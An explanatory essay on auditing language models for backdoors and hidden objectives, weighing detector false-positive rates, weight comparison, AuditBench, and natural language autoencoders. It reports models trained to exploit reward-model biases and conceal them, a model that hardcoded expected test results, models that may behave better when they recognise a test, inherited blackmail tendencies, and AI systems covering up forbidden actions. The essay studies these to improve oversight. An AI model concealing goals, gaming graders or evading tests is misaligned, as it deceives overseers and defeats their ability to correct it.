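If few models are altered, a detector that is right most of the time can still be wrong about nearly every model it flags. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that AI agents had built detectors that, without access to the original weights, flagged 91.4 per cent of altered models and 9.7 per cent of unaltered ones.

Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which 100 are altered. The detectors flag about 91 of the altered models, but they also flag about 9,690 of the 99,900 unaltered ones. Only about one flag in 107 is right. In general, if a share b of all models is altered, the share of flags that are right is

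0.914b / (0.914b + 0.097(1 − b)).

| Share of models altered | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

The scan still provides information. If one model in 1,000 is altered, a flag raises the probability that a given model is altered from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 10,500. These results may be enough to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to reject a supplier's model.

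For half of the flags to be right at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 1,100. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector is this good takes roughly 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner had no false positives on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 21 per cent. However, the scanner also produces a candidate trigger, so anyone can run the model with and without that string and see what changes. Ruling out a false alarm then takes a few minutes of testing, whereas a flag without a candidate trigger leaves the auditor to do the whole search.

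The same arithmetic applies to the probe for sleeper agents, with prompts instead of models. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger and the alarm sounds on 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The probe's AUC of 0.993 doesn't show whether it would do better, because AUC averages performance over all thresholds, and a monitor for rare events needs a threshold that produces very few false alarms.

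A trustworthy copy of the original weights makes detection much easier. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified model (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). If a company receives a model that should be an exact copy, any difference is a reason to reject it. A fine-tuned model is harder to judge, because legitimate training changes its weights too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and reports that this helps an auditor find behaviour that researchers had planted, including backdoors.

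Comparing a model's weights with a reference copy reveals only what changed after the developer made the copy. If the backdoor came from poisoned documents in the original training data, both sets of weights contain it, so the comparison won't reveal it.

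## How can a hidden objective be told from a recurring pattern of outputs?

A hidden objective can influence many of a model's ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor affects only a tiny share of them. An auditor looking for a hidden objective then has plenty of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose the auditor asks a new model to review 50 business plans, and it praises 45 of them. The model may be pursuing high scores from whoever rates its answers, with praise as one way to get them. It may instead have a habit of praising business plans, perhaps alongside other, unrelated habits. Or the auditor may have happened to pick good plans.

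### Predictions that separate the explanations

| Explanation | New situations | Changed incentives | Intervention on the proposed internal cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objective | New behaviours appear wherever they would earn a high score | Behaviour follows the reward | One change weakens many behaviours |
| Separate habits | Only the familiar behaviours appear | Little change | Each change affects one habit |
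| Choice of prompts | Weak plans get criticism | No consistent change | No part matters for praise in particular |

The predictions about incentives are the most distinctive, because a model with an objective acts on what it has learned about how to achieve it. If the tester mentions that the raters prefer harsh reviews, a model that pursues high scores should become harsher, while a model with a fixed habit should keep praising. But an obedient model might also become harsher because it treats the remark as an instruction, so the test is more informative if what the raters reward conflicts with what the user asks for.

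*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Small changes to the prompt altered the effect, which did not seem to recur on the public version of the model. The test shows that a stated reward can change an answer in one setting, but it does not show that the model has an objective that operates across situations.

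Finding a common cause for a pattern of outputs counts against separate habits, but the cause can be a broad disposition with no objective behind it. In preliminary work from November 2025, Anthropic studied multiple-choice questions on which a model's accuracy fell from 100 to 48.1 per cent when the user stated a harmful purpose. Steering a single feature related to refusal recovered most of the lost accuracy. The wrong answers therefore had a common cause, which was probably the model's ordinary tendency to refuse harmful requests. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might instead have suspected a plan to hide what the model knows.

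### A model trained to exploit its graders

The best-studied hidden objective is one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained into a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, as described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

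Training had never rewarded the model for exploiting the other five biases. If the model had merely learned 47 habits, it would have had little reason to exploit them, but an objective of pleasing reward models would cover them too. The model did exploit biases from this group, which is good evidence for one structure behind the many behaviours.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that structure in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces circuits in a model of the same kind. They found features for the general idea of reward-model bias. These features were often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything, so the objective seemed to have become part of how the model represented its role as an assistant. This fits the first row of the table better than the second, because separate habits would not need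 a shared feature that is active before any of them is relevant.

Marks and colleagues also held a blind auditing game, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three teams found the objective, using SAEs, prompts designed to expose it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data and failed, but one team is too few to show how much that access matters.

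Later experiments suggest that the SAE's training data mattered a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with auditing agents, language models that investigate on their own. These agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which would be little help if no such documents existed.

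### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Tests on one model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using examples of good concealment and, for some models, examples of confessions to avoid.

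The documents alone made the models behave as described. This complicates the evidence from the five untrained biases, because the Haiku model had been trained on documents about all 52 biases and might have learned some of the behaviors directly from the text. But its documents described the preferences of reward models, so it still had to connect those preferences with its own answers. A cleaner test would introduce a new, invented bias only when the test begins.

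An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
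| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent. Without these prompts, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat. The tools work partly by taking the model being tested out of the role in which it learned to conceal things. When one model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs.

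Tools that look inside the network gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The hardest targets were models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, where the average success rate was 22.2 per cent and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

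The agents often missed a hidden behavior even when they had evidence of it. One model wrote the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem, and its SAE features were related to the formats of competitive programming problems. The agents saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

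*AuditBench* mostly measures whether an agent can name a behaviour. An agent that reports "this model encourages emotional attachment" gets credit without showing whether the model pursues attachment as a goal or merely has a warm style. The Haiku model is still the better test for identifying what causes a pattern.

### Reading activations as text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to that model with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into words. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by

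1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average one. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on accounts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and imagined what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. This gave the verbaliser a readable style to start from but, as they acknowledge, also introduced unknown biases. To check the descriptions for hidden codes, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

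In the new auditing game, the agent had to establish that the model's odd behaviours exploited known biases of reward models. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with NLAs. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. NLAs helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

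Even so, about six audits in seven failed. At a 13 per cent success rate, ten independent audits would have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would still have to identify it. Agents that could search the pretraining documents alone did well without NLAs because they soon found the invented study.

A successful report could also be right for the wrong reason. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contain traces of the invented study. It might decode "chocolate" from an activation and add the connection to reward models from those weights. The results from NLAs trained on a later layer count against this explanation. Their verbalisers had the same starting point, but their output often included particular biases and not reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had also used a different method to locate a feature for reward-model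 bias at the layer where the connection did appear.

The success criterion also fails to distinguish a model that encodes the match between a behaviour and a bias from one that pursues high scores. A model that had been trained on the invented study and had separately picked up a habit of including chocolate might have activations that encode both. To show that the objective drives the behaviour, an auditor would have to alter the representation of reward and check whether the model stops including chocolate.

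### Checking a reading by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of intervention in the odd-number experiment. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference to steer the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably acted on how the model represented the reward. A similar edit to a poem, changing a rabbit to a mouse, worked only about half the time.

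Training data can also confirm an interpretation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such prompt, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that someone had translated training questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found data with this mistake, which had caused the behavior.

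In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception, which could have led to a serious accusation. But they did so only at the misreported answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate trace of the model's features supported a simpler explanation, that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on its own answer.

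Individual claims in these descriptions are often false, and sometimes quote phrases that do not occur in the text. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby words. These findings come from claims about the text, which researchers can check. Nobody knows whether claims about a model's reasoning follow the same pattern.

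The researchers faced this problem when they used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. They could not observe recognition directly, so they changed conditions that should make it more or less likely. Signs of recognition became more common when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and less common when they steered it away. More realistic prompts produced the same number of signs or fewer, though some of the differences were too small to be meaningful.

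The researchers also needed to know how often an NLA reports a test when there is none. They counted a conversation as positive if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, so even rare errors could make a conversation count as positive. Two of 50 conversations from real programming work were positive, and both were about designing tests. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 per cent, so this control alone is weak. According to Anthropic, the rate was below 1 per cent for conversations on its public chat service, compared with 16 per cent for a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent for a standard coding benchmark. Those differences are much harder to explain as noise.

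### Planted objectives may be too easy to find

All these audits rely on models that someone gave objectives or behaviours through brief, specialised training. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that such training leaves readable traces. They ran a model on the first few words of unrelated text, before and after fine-tuning, and compared its activations. The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding it to the model's activations produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into that data largely removed the trace.

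An auditor might find a planted objective by detecting traces of the recent training that planted it, without being able to detect objectives in general. An objective that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this as a limitation of *AuditBench*. Reliance on these traces may also help explain why their models were harder to audit when they had learned from demonstrations, since half of those conversations were ordinary. Results on *AuditBench* are therefore better evidence of which tools fail on easy targets than of which would succeed on hard ones.

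### Traits that no document shows

Searching the training data doesn't help if the cause is spread thinly through it. Developers often train a student model on answers written by a teacher model, a process called distillation, and the student can inherit the teacher's unwanted traits. Removing every answer that obviously displays those traits may not prevent this.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two inherited traits in a version of Gemini, Google's language model: confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. Perhaps the student learned something from the new teacher's answers that overrode the traits, but could still learn the traits from the remaining data when the prompts were dropped.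 The researchers still don't know which features of the data carry these traits.

Comparing two datasets can reveal differences too small to notice when reading documents one by one. Suppose answers from a flattering teacher score, on average, 0.1 standard deviations higher for warmth than answers from a neutral teacher. Nobody could tell from a single answer which teacher wrote it. But with 10,000 answers from each, the difference between the two averages would be about seven times its standard error.

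*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studies this problem with Phantom Transfer, an experimental setup that provides data from both a poisoned teacher and a clean one. The paper reports that its method, GradDiff, can identify the planted trait even when the trait isn't known in advance, which is encouraging for cases where no document looks suspicious. But Phantom Transfer is a controlled test with a known answer, and a developer who finds a strange trait in a finished model rarely has a clean version of the training data for comparison.

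The trait may be easier to find inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* examines students that acquire a preference, such as a liking for owls, from unrelated text. In two open models, a single direction added to the activations accounted for the student's behaviour. A pattern that isn't visible in any document can therefore have a simple cause in the network. But this direction, like the refusal feature, carries a preference, and a model can prefer owls without having a hidden objective.

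### False accusations and control models

An auditor can wrongly attribute a pattern of outputs to a hidden objective even if every observation in her report is accurate, because a model's recurring behaviors can look as if they serve a single objective when they don't.

An investigator's tools can also produce false evidence. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and agents wasted time following up these confessions. The scoring hides this problem because a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. In a real investigation, the nine wrong guesses would be false accusations. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show what an agent would report about a model without one.

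A control model lacks the hidden objective and serves the same purpose as the random networks used to test SAEs. The auditor should investigate the control and the suspect model with the same tools, without knowing which is which. The best control depends on the mistake she wants to rule out.

| Control model | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|
| The same model before the suspect training | The pattern was already there |
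| A model with the same kind of training but no planted objective | The method finds an objective in any model |
| A model with the same habits, each trained separately | Real habits look like one objective |
| A model that read the same documents but never learned to act on them | Knowledge looks like a motive |

In *AuditBench*, all the models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This comparison matters for behaviours such as flattery, which ordinary models also show. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that compares a model's internals before and after problematic fine-tuning and selects the SAE features that changed most. Comparing with the earlier model rules out features that were active all along, but many of the remaining differences may be harmless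 effects of the training.

The third and fourth controls are the most relevant to hidden objectives. If an auditor would write the same report about a model with 52 unrelated habits, the report on the Haiku model is not evidence of an objective. Auditors also need many controls. By the same arithmetic as for rare triggers, 20 audits of control models with no accusations are still compatible with a false-accusation rate of about 14 per cent.

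### How much mechanism an investigation needs

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities substantially over the previous year. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. It now concentrates on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

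One reason for the change is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A second reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved outside planned experiments, carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which circumstances influenced its decision.

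Answering those questions usually requires understanding only part of a mechanism. Researchers explained the Russian answers by examining one internal representation, changing the prompt and looking at the training data, without tracing a circuit. The calculator case also required a partial trace, because two explanations of the same answer had very different implications. Researchers need more evidence to claim that a model has a hidden objective. They must show that one internal cause drives several behaviours and that these behaviours change with the model's information about what will achieve the objective.

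Showing that a model has no hidden objective is harder than explaining an incident. An auditor who read only the later layer of the Haiku model would have found its odd preferences but missed what connected them. Before she can count finding nothing as evidence that there is no hidden objective, she needs to know where one would appear and whether her tools could detect it there. She still needs to know this under the new priorities, and a partial account of one incident won't tell her.
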